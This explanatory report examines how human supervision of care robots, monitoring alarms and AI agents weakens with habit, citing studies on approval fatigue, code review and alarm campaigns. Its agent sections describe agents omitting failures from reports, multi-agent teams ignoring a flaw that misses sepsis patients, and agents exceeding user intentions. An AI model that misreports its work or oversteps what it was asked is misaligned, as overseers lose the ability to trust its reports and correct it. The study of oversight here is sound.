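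### Visiting workers, medicine dispensers and companion dolls

A care worker who makes two half-hour visits a day is in the home for about 4% of the time, but while there she can compare the machine's records with what she finds. An app may show that a robot gave its lunch reminder at noon, and she may still find the lunch in the fridge at five. A relative checking the app from work would see only the reminder.

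A visiting care worker may not think of herself as supervising the robot. If the family bought it, her employer might not have trained her to use it or given her access to its records, and a different worker may come the next day. She may also have only enough time to wash and dress the person, and she may shorten the visit further if she assumes the robot will detect anything she misses.

Automatic medicine dispensers can replace some home care visits, and the Nordic countries use them in this way. A dispenser releases a dose at a set time, reminds the person to take it, and alerts a relative or care service if they do not. It can record that somebody removed the packet, but not whether the person swallowed the tablets. A worker who hands over the tablets can see the person swallow them, and may also notice a swollen ankle or an empty fridge.

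Suppose a person used to have four visits a day for medicines, and now has one every two weeks to refill a dispenser. That cuts in-person medicine checks from 56 to one over two weeks. Someone who is otherwise well may welcome this, because they no longer have to wait at home for a worker four times a day. But the 55 lost visits may also have been the service's main chance to notice if the person was becoming confused.

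The dispensers also create a new job for whoever answers the alerts. In an invented home care service, 200 people have dispensers that each release four doses a day, and 2% of doses lead to an alert:

alerts per day = 200 × 4 × 0.02 = 16

If each alert takes ten minutes, including a phone call and sometimes a visit, the service spends 160 minutes a day on alerts. When it expands to 400 people, this doubles to 320 minutes, more than five hours. A manager who counted only the saved visits might not have assigned anyone to handle the alerts.

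The worker will probably start to wait before phoning, since many people take their tablets late. Waiting is sensible if she knows which medicines can safely be taken late, but it is dangerous if she treats a missed blood thinner like a missed vitamin, or if someone who usually takes their tablets late has had a stroke this time.

The work of supervision grows in a similar way in South Korea, where social workers supervise companion dolls and automated phone calls for older people living alone. An automated system can contact hundreds of people every morning, which no social worker could do, but somebody must decide whether each person who doesn't respond is out, asleep or lying on the floor. If a service enrols twice as many people, somebody will have to make about twice as many of these decisions, even if the calls become cheaper.

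The extra work can still be worthwhile. If a person who used to see a social worker once a month doesn't answer, someone may now notice within a day. Whether anyone visits that soon depends on how many other people failed to answer that morning.

### Remote operators who drive the robot

In some cases the overseer both watches and steers the machine. NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is meant to tidy, fold laundry and do other housework. Frail people could use it for chores that home care workers do now, though it isn't primarily a care robot.

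When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported that a remote operator had to control the robot for every task while looking through its cameras. But according to The Robot Report, 1X said that NEO would be able to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day, and that owners could book an operator for chores it had not learned.

A year later, operators were still important. *Humanoids Have Finally Come to Apartments* (October 2026), in the Russian magazine Computerra, describes NEO as a $20,000 robot controlled by a person in a virtual reality headset. 1X planned to deliver the first robots by the end of 2026, but OODA Loop reports that the company had not specified which tasks they would do without human help.

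An operator steering a robot has to pay attention to it, so complacency is less of a problem than with a phone alert. But this supervision lasts only for the booked session. Even during the session, the operator cannot catch the robot if it trips, which the Associated Press story identifies as a danger to people with limited mobility.

Protecting privacy also restricts what an operator can see. 1X promised that NEO would never enter certain areas of the home and that the faces of people around it could be blurred. Both measures are reasonable, since the operator is a stranger looking into someone's home. But blurring can hide signs of pain, and so could the grey images at the Swedish nursing home. The robots in Milan and Badajoz could not enter bathrooms, partly for privacy, although people often fall there.

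Operators are also expensive. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives the subscription price as $499 a month. Assuming an operator costs $20 an hour, the entire subscription would pay for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, and leave nothing for the robot. At that price, a company has a strong reason to build robots that need less steering and to have each operator look after several homes.

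The operator's job would then change from driving one robot to waiting for any of several robots to need help. Suppose each robot needs help for three minutes in every hour, at random times. When one robot calls, the chance that at least one of the others also needs help is

1 − 0.95^(n − 1)

where n is the number of robots that the operator covers.

| Robots per operator | Chance that another robot also needs help |
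|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 62% |

With 20 robots, calls for help would fill about all of the operator's time, leaving none to check robots that had not called. With ten robots, half the operator's time would be free on average, but more than a third of calls would still overlap with another. The real figures would probably be worse at busy times, because many households want help with breakfast at the same hour and an internet fault can affect several homes at once.

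Luperto and colleagues' technicians supported only a few robots and still relied on residents to report many of the problems. A company with thousands of homes would depend even more on its software to choose which ones an operator sees. Even an attentive, skilled operator could then never learn about a robot that had failed without sending an alert.

### What a home does not have

If the midnight search in Milan had happened in a care home, a new shift would have arrived a few hours later. Someone would probably have asked why the robot was in the wrong room, and a worker might have filled in an incident report. If the same thing happened three times in a month, a manager who read the reports could notice the pattern. The Milan resident had to decide by himself whether the incident was worth mentioning.

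The research team's log partly served as an incident report, and was better in one respect because it recorded what happened while everyone was asleep. But it was useful only if the team read it. Most families would depend on the supplier to keep such a log, and the supplier may be reluctant to tell them how often its machine fails for fear of losing their business.

A family also has nothing to compare its machine with. In the trial, one robot lost its position 13 times in ten weeks and another 79 times in twelve. Luperto and colleagues could see the difference because they had data from all ten homes. The person with the second robot might have thought that getting lost six or seven times a week was normal.

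Inspectors do not usually visit private homes to ask who answers the alerts. A relative who gradually stops checking the app breaks no rule, falsifies no record and has no colleague who might mention it. Care home inspections miss a great deal, particularly at night, but the possibility of an inspection gives managers a reason to write down who is responsible.

Supervision at home does have some advantages. A daughter who looks after one person receives far fewer alerts than a night worker with 40 residents. She can tell from her father's voice on the phone whether he is well, and she can unplug a faulty machine without asking a manager. Her supervision might last longer than a care worker's because she cares so much about him. But if she falls ill or goes on holiday, there is no rota to show that nobody is covering for her.

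## Do people supervise AI agents less as they get used to them?

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, with or without a robot body. A daughter who already watches over her father through an app could use one to order his medicines and pay his bills. She would then be supervising work that happens out of her sight, in pharmacy and bank accounts.

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them widely. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, and often asks for permission first. The user can judge each request, approve everything in advance, interrupt the agent while it works, or inspect the result. Approvals and interruptions leave records, so researchers know more about how people supervise coding agents than how they supervise care robots.

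### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compares new and experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Interruptions also became more common. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

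Anthropic favours the interpretation that as people get used to an agent, they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, though they may instead be growing careless and no longer looking at what it does. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one and seldom need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users don't just start the agent and walk away, but it doesn't show that they catch as many mistakes as before. They may set harder tasks, so more goes wrong. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a large sample of interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder, a news site, was more sceptical about the same figures, reporting that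 experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The comparison may also partly reflect differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it by then, much as care homes put away the robots that caused trouble. Claude Code also originally asked for approval of every action, so some users may just have changed a setting that never suited them.

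Other data fit the more favourable reading, that people may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew their subject well delegated more. Each of their instructions led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions were about twice as likely to end in a success that the records could confirm. In another Anthropic study, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months also succeeded more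 often than newer users.

Users who delegate a lot can therefore be competent. But success here means that a Claude model read the session and judged that the user got what they wanted. A user can succeed this way for months and still fail to notice a harmful action.

### Who reads the approval requests?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests concern harmless commands. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to disagree when asked a broader question.

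In an experiment, a research firm hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, at some point in each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This drop happened within a single session, so it resembles fatigue during a shift more than a decline in supervision over a year. The testers were also working in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

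Anthropic used the experiment to justify having software check each of Claude Code's actions instead of asking the user. The software blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but pointed out that the software still let 11% through.

From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans used the automatic check unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic was open about delegating supervision to the check, but a customer who never looks at the settings has not chosen this and may believe that the agent still asks first.

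Programmers also describe this fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, 21% said they approved requests by default, and just under half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

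These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think the 34% is probably too low. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer. They seem to ration their attention, which is sensible as long as they can recognize the dangerous requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of oversight.

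*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to household use. In it, 113 people without a background in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

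The 35 people who set rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which left most of the decisions for later. Together they faced 245 actions that exceeded their instructions. They let 148 (about 60%) through, including 133 that they had personally approved. The group that judged every action let roughly 40% through, about 20 percentage points less.

Yan's participants supervised the assistant for only one simulated day, so habit built up over months cannot explain these results. A relative's supervision could be weak from the start and have little room to weaken further, as with the healthcare assistant in Essex who learned to use Oxevision for observations from the beginning.

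### Do people check finished work less over time?

The best record of the same people supervising AI agents over several months comes from open-source software, where volunteers and employees review each proposed change before accepting it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had judged at least ten such changes over seven months in 2025.

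| | Reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews | Reviewers' latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' proposals also stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't approving more of them merely because there was less to read.

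Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no independent measure of how good their code was. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better code is not the whole explanation. However, experience and date rise together for every reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

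About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers had more proposals waiting. They may therefore have scrutinized proposals less partly because they were short of time, as staff might be on an understaffed night shift.

An experiment can avoid the uncertainty about quality by planting faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed an automatic check, so the user could see that something was wrong. In the rest, it passed the check but contained a hidden fault.

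Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the fault, and went without typing for a larger share of that time, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An app that measured supervision by taps and clicks could therefore record careful supervision as inactivity.

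Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only until it next completed a task correctly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The drop remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but its size is very uncertain because those 11 cases came from six people.

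The same experiment's findings on experience are somewhat reassuring. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. People who often used agents did no worse than those who seldom did. Knowledge of the programming language mattered more, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the faults and beginners 17%.

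Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that people examine individual actions less as they get used to an agent, but weaker evidence that they miss more mistakes. To establish the latter, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, as Yu and colleagues did, while planting a known number of faults.

### What the agent leaves out

A relative would seldom see the commands a household agent runs. She would mostly see the agent's own account of what it had done, which may be incomplete. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of respondents said they doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

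Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can write reports that conceal failures. For example, an agent might not mention that a missing file stopped it from finishing part of a task.

After an omission of this kind, the report looks the same as it would if the job had been done properly, so even a conscientious overseer has no reason to investigate. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions. Reading the explanation more carefully would not solve that problem.

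Mistakes can also go unnoticed when work passes between agents. A household might have one agent for medicines, another for bills and a third that coordinates them and writes the weekly report. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

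lowest possible average cost = (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between catching sepsis cases and saving money. The team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between one and five points for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on another.

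Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and to discover that it would miss patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, a single agent's average advantage across the models shrank from 24 points to four. The link was weaker in the news task. All five models belonged to Anthropic's Claude family.

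In a household, the bills agent might cancel a pharmacy delivery subscription to save money. The medicines agent might then detect a missed delivery but do nothing because payments were outside its task. If the weekly report included neither event, the relative could not connect them.

### How far does the comparison with care systems go?

People who supervise AI agents face several of the same pressures as care workers who supervise monitoring systems. Serious failures are rare, and supervisors have other things to do. Checking less saves time right away, while any harm comes later, if at all. An approval request, like a bed sensor alert, interrupts someone and nearly always turns out to be harmless.

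If a night worker ignores an alert, a resident who has fallen stays on the floor, whereas if a user approves an agent's request without reading it, the agent does something new, such as sending a payment. Once the user has switched on automatic approval, the agent continues unless she stops it.

Agents also work faster than care robots and monitoring systems. In Anthropic's data, a single instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. In a separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore see less of what agents do on complex tasks, where more can go wrong.

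An agent can make a wider range of mistakes than a sensor, too. Staff at the Swedish nursing home could learn a sensor's blind spots because it had one job in one room. An agent with access to email, a bank account and a pharmacy can fail in ways nobody anticipated. The wall sensor also logged times and events in fixed categories, whereas an agent chooses what to put in its report.

An update can make what users have learned about an agent out of date. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model went beyond the user's intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 had, although still rarely. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks. Someone who had worked out over six months when to trust an agent would have to work it out again after either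 update, and might not know that the update had happened.

Agents are easier to supervise in other respects. They can ask their users questions, whereas a bed sensor cannot ask whether a resident is meant to be up. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Many digital actions can also be undone. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its customer sample as irreversible, although it could not see what happened afterwards.

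Much of this advantage depends on the work being software. A programmer can run code to see whether it works before anyone relies on it, but a son without medical training cannot test his mother's list of medicines that way, and nobody can take back a tablet she has swallowed. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be slower to move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work, or may do so differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

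Many of the programmers would probably hesitate to use a household agent at all. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which is access a household agent needs to read a letter from the doctor.

### An invented example: one mother's medicines and bills

Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone and takes six medicines. An AI agent reads her doctor's letters, sets her medicine reminders, orders repeat prescriptions and pays her bills. Her son lives two hours away and supervises the agent from his phone. The household and all the figures are invented.

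The agent takes 25 actions a week that could matter if they went wrong. In the first week, the son sees each one before it happens. By month six, he lets the agent place repeat orders, change reminders and make any payment under £150 without showing him first, and he reads a weekly summary instead.

| What the son sees | Week one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to approve | 25 | 2 |
| Medicines | Name, dose and reason for each change | "Medicines up to date" |
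| Bills | Company, amount and due date for each payment | Total paid this week |
| Letters from the doctor | A copy of each letter | Nothing, unless the agent raises a question |
| Time he spends | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, would describe him as moving from "approver" to "observer", the last two of five roles that a user can take. He had good reasons to move. If one action in 200 contains an important mistake, the chance of seeing none at all in the first four weeks is

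0.995^100 = 0.61

so he will probably spend more than three hours in that month finding nothing wrong. Over a year, checking all 1,300 actions would take about 43 hours. There would be between six and seven mistakes, and if he recognised four out of five of them, he would spend about eight hours on each one he caught. That is a poor use of time if the mistake is a gas bill paid twice, and a good one if it is a wrong dose.

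In month four, the supplier updates the agent. Until then, the agent asked the son for help whenever it could not open a document. The new version more often carries on without mentioning the problem. The son doesn't know this, so he still assumes that a week without questions means nothing has gone wrong.

In month six, the doctor cuts the mother's blood pressure dose from two tablets a day to one and confirms the change in an attached letter. The agent cannot open the attachment, so it keeps reminding her to take two. In the same week, it pays a home insurance bill that has risen from £90 to £140. The son sees her medicines listed as up to date and a total of £212 for the week's payments. In week one, he would have received the letter himself and seen the insurance payment as a separate request.

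The son's app would show two approvals that week whether he had become careless or had found a better way to supervise. A careless son would only glance at the summary, but one who had changed his method would go through his mother's bank statement on Sunday and find the £140. He would then ring to ask about her appointment and learn that the doctor wants her to take fewer tablets.

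## What keeps supervision working after the first months?

The son's Sunday checks protect his mother only while he keeps making them. Care homes and hospitals have the same problem, because the measures that keep people supervising a machine can lapse too. Good results in the first few months are therefore weak evidence that these measures will still work in the second year.

### Fewer false alerts

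Staff can cut false alerts by changing a system's settings or by no longer monitoring people who don't need it. Either change should reduce alarm fatigue and free the time they spend on alerts that need no action.

Evidence on whether such gains last comes from children in hospital with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Hospitals often monitor these children's blood oxygen continuously with a sensor, although American guidelines discourage this for children who are not receiving extra oxygen. *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse among infants* (Kern-Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found 6.7 alarms an hour when monitoring went against the guidelines and 0.5 when it followed them.

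*Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (2023) followed six hospitals through a campaign to reduce needless monitoring. Staff received education and feedback on how often they were doing it. Across 2,053 observations, the share of children monitored needlessly fell from 53% to 22%, then rose to 37% after the education and feedback stopped. Needless monitoring fell and then rose again at every hospital.

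On a ward with 20 of these children, the figures from the two papers would imply

alarms per hour = 20 × (6.7p + 0.5(1 − p))

where p is the share of children whom staff monitor needlessly.

| | Monitored needlessly | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 53% | 76 |
| During the campaign | 22% | 37 |
| After it ended | 37% | 56 |

About half of the improvement disappeared. "Those reductions are hard to sustain," Christopher Bonafide, who leads this research, told the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (Bonafide, 2024), a conference abstract, describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 38 hospitals to education and feedback, either alone or with decision support in the electronic patient record. Software can stay in place after a campaign ends, but its prompts add to the alerts that doctors can learn to dismiss.

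New default settings may last longer because nobody has to repeat the decision for each patient. But in an intensive care pilot, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*, found that new defaults and standard training did not solve alarm fatigue. Staff can also adapt the settings to each patient, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, point out that nurses may not do this because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself, so alarm fatigue can help false alarms persist.

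A project in anaesthesia had better results. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reports that problems with monitor alarm thresholds fell from 25 of 30 surgical patients to 14 of 30 after staff adopted a set of recommended practices. The groups were small, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

Cutting alerts can also cause staff to miss emergencies. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) set out to cut one common type of alarm from 14 to 7 per patient each hour. They also tracked how long infants' oxygen levels stayed within the target range, to check whether fewer alarms made care worse. A care home could similarly count the falls that staff discover without an alert.

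### Time to visit people

Cutting false alerts from 20 to 10 a night would save the invented care home 40 minutes, enough for about 26 room visits of a minute and a half each. Other work will probably fill those minutes unless the manager puts the visits on the rota. One worker could carry the alert phone while the other makes visits uninterrupted, and they could swap halfway through the night. Hospitals can also protect staff time by sending robots only when staff are free to help the robots.

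Protected time helps with short staffing, which training cannot fix. In the invented home, a full round of 40 rooms takes an hour, or half of the spare time when both workers are present. If that is too much, staff could visit ten rooms a night, chosen at random, in 15 minutes. Each resident would then get an extra visit every four nights on average, which is far too seldom to find someone who has just fallen but could reveal a slipped sensor or a gradual change in health. The evidence for protected time is mostly arithmetic like this and accounts from staff, such as those on the Essex wards.

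### Planted tests

A manager can stage an emergency to find out whether staff respond. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Security officers rarely see a real weapon, and people tend to miss things that seldom appear. The added pictures give officers more practice and regular feedback.

Between 2010 and 2012, researchers staged cardiac emergencies in the emergency department of a large academic hospital. They marked an empty room as occupied, connected the monitor to a device that imitated a dangerous heart rhythm, and waited three minutes. Staff noticed in one of 20 tests. The hospital had installed the monitoring system in 2005, and two of the four computers that ran it no longer started by the time of the tests. Staff consistently ignored the alarms at its central stations.

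The researchers repaired the equipment, moved and added screens, adjusted alarm thresholds and showed staff how to use the system. Staff noticed 4 of 10 staged emergencies partway through the project and 11 of 20 at the end, even though 124 of the 127 alarms for one type of dangerous rhythm were still false. So people can become more responsive while most alarms remain false. But the first two people to respond to each test received gift certificates, and nobody ran tests overnight. The last tests also took place soon after the changes, so they don't show whether staff would still have responded a year later.

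Tests can also show what happens when the first person misses an alarm. For *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023) staged critical low-oxygen alarms on children's wards. They identified backups that included a second notification and teamwork among colleagues.

A care home could send test alerts from an empty room. In the invented home, one test a night would greatly increase the share of alerts that are either real or planted:

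(0.19 + 1) ÷ (20.19 + 1) = 0.056, or about one in 18

Without test alerts, only one alert in 106 would be worth answering. Each test would take about four minutes. Staff should know that tests happen but be unable to recognise them, and they need a clear rule to treat every alert as real. A manager may hesitate to send a test on a very busy night, because it could take a worker away from someone in pain. But if she tests only on quiet nights, she will not learn how staff respond under pressure.

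The number of tests determines how small a decline a home could detect. If staff answer 80% of alerts in time, the margin of error for a year's results is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of tests.

| Tests in a year | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | ±23 percentage points |
| 52 (weekly) | ±11 percentage points |
| 365 (nightly) | ±4 percentage points |

Monthly tests could reveal a complete breakdown, such as a dead phone, but not a fall from 80% to 70%.

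### Logs, practice and a date to decide

Researchers seldom measure alarm fatigue by watching people respond. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found 16 uses of questionnaires and only six of direct observation or measurement. An alert log is cheaper than an observer and covers every night.

Someone outside the unit should review the supervision, because a manager who has grown used to half-tested sensors may see nothing wrong. The reviewer should look at the slowest responses as well as the median, which is still two minutes if staff answer nine alerts in two minutes each and the tenth in 40. Staff could also learn to close alerts quickly without going to the room, so the reviewer needs to compare a sample of alerts with records of visits. The review might take an hour or two a month. The bronchiolitis study suggests that a home should budget for it permanently, since much of the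 benefit of feedback can disappear when the feedback ends.

Regular work without the system might counter loss of skill, but the evidence from the colonoscopy studies is mixed. Doctors in both Japan and Poland kept doing some examinations without AI, but unaided detection fell only in the Polish clinics.

To practice judging a resident's condition without the system, a worker could visit before looking at the screen, note how the person seems, and then compare her impression with the system's record. This takes little effort beyond the visit, and it might reveal mistakes by either the worker or the sensor. The fall detector would stay on, because switching it off for practice would put residents at risk. New staff could spend their first weeks making rounds in person to learn what each resident looks like when well.

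Making one named person responsible for checking the system can prevent everyone from assuming that a colleague is doing it. Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming a safety lead made their teams of AI agents behave more safely. In a care home, this person needs paid hours for the job and a deputy, so that supervision continues when they are ill.

An expiry date addresses organisational drift by giving a home a reason to reconsider a system it might otherwise keep using for years. The North East London trust reviewed Oxevision because the contract was due to end, but one case doesn't show that expiry dates usually work, and renewal can become a formality. The home also needs a realistic way to manage without the system, and it may not have one if it has already cut its night shift.

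### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses (Annex III) and in some regulated products (Annex I), such as many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

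The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, override the system's output and stop it in a safe state. A safe stop can be complicated in care. If an agent runs someone's medicine reminders, stopping it is safe only if somebody else takes over the reminders.

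The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the law's term for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Neither article requires anyone to measure supervision after deployment. A care home could comply by training a worker and monitoring the machine, yet never find out that the worker takes twice as long to respond as she did a year ago. If it keeps only six months of logs, it will have deleted the records needed to make that comparison.

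Suppliers could close part of this gap. Article 14 lets them specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions. A supplier could write regular test alerts or a yearly review of response times into those instructions. The European Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on how suppliers should monitor their systems after sale, and it could recommend such measures in that guidance.

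Other changes in the 2026 regulation will limit the Act's effect on care robots. Rules for AI in machinery, which can include robots, are moving into a separate machinery law. The Commission must carry over the design requirements, including those for oversight, but it does not have to carry over Article 26, so that article's duty to assign trained overseers would not automatically apply to a care home with such a robot. Suppliers can also keep selling high-risk models that were on the market before the deadline, without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

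The EU AI Act exempts families who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on deployers (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act). A company that sells a family a high-risk system must still design it for human oversight, but the family has no legal duty to oversee it.

In February 2025, NHS England published more specific guidance for psychiatric wards, *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*. Under its eight principles, hospitals should not use technology to make up for low staffing by reducing the time that staff spend with patients. If a hospital expects technology to free staff time, it should test whether this happens and whether staff then spend the time with patients.

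The guidance includes several of the remedies above. Each patient's care plan must say when staff will next review the use of the technology. Staff need refresher training, and temporary workers must also receive the minimum training. Hospitals must have a plan for withdrawing the system, and must repeat their assessment if they want to use it in a new setting. This last rule would apply to a trust that moved cameras from a seclusion suite into ordinary bedrooms, as North East London did before the guidance existed.

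Hospitals must also regularly measure how the technology affects patients' treatment and experience. The guidance does not require them to measure missed observations or response times. Patients' outcomes matter more than either, but serious harm is rare, so a ward could still have good outcomes long after staff stopped checking properly.

The *Brief guide* from the CQC, England's care regulator, comes closer to requiring evidence of supervision. It says that hospitals should not use contactless monitoring to reduce staff numbers, and that staff should be able to show that they are meeting patients' needs for in-person care.

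Enforcement is weak. NSUN criticised the NHS England principles for asking trusts to act legally and ethically "without obliging them to do so". In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), the campaign group Stop Oxevision accuses regulators of passing responsibility to one another. It reports that NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC after the campaigners carried out their own review. If that account is right, unpaid former patients did some of the outside review that a regulator or health service could have done.

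### Who could do this in a private home?

A household has no manager to test how relatives respond to alerts or to read the log. The supplier is in the best position to do both, because it already holds the data and can send test alerts cheaply. One test a month is too few to measure a single family's supervision precisely, but a supplier with 1,000 homes would have 12,000 results a year and could learn whether relatives generally respond more slowly in their second year. The supplier might not want to publish the answer, so an outside body would need access to the results.

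A care service could employ people to watch the alerts and respond to them. It could phone when a relative misses an alert or send someone to the door, and its visiting workers could compare the machine's records with what they find. But each watcher can supervise only a limited number of homes. PSNet, an American patient safety website, cites research on hospital monitoring in which watchers responsible for more than 40 patients took significantly longer to identify serious events. The service would also need enough staff nearby to make visits, which would probably cost more than the watching.

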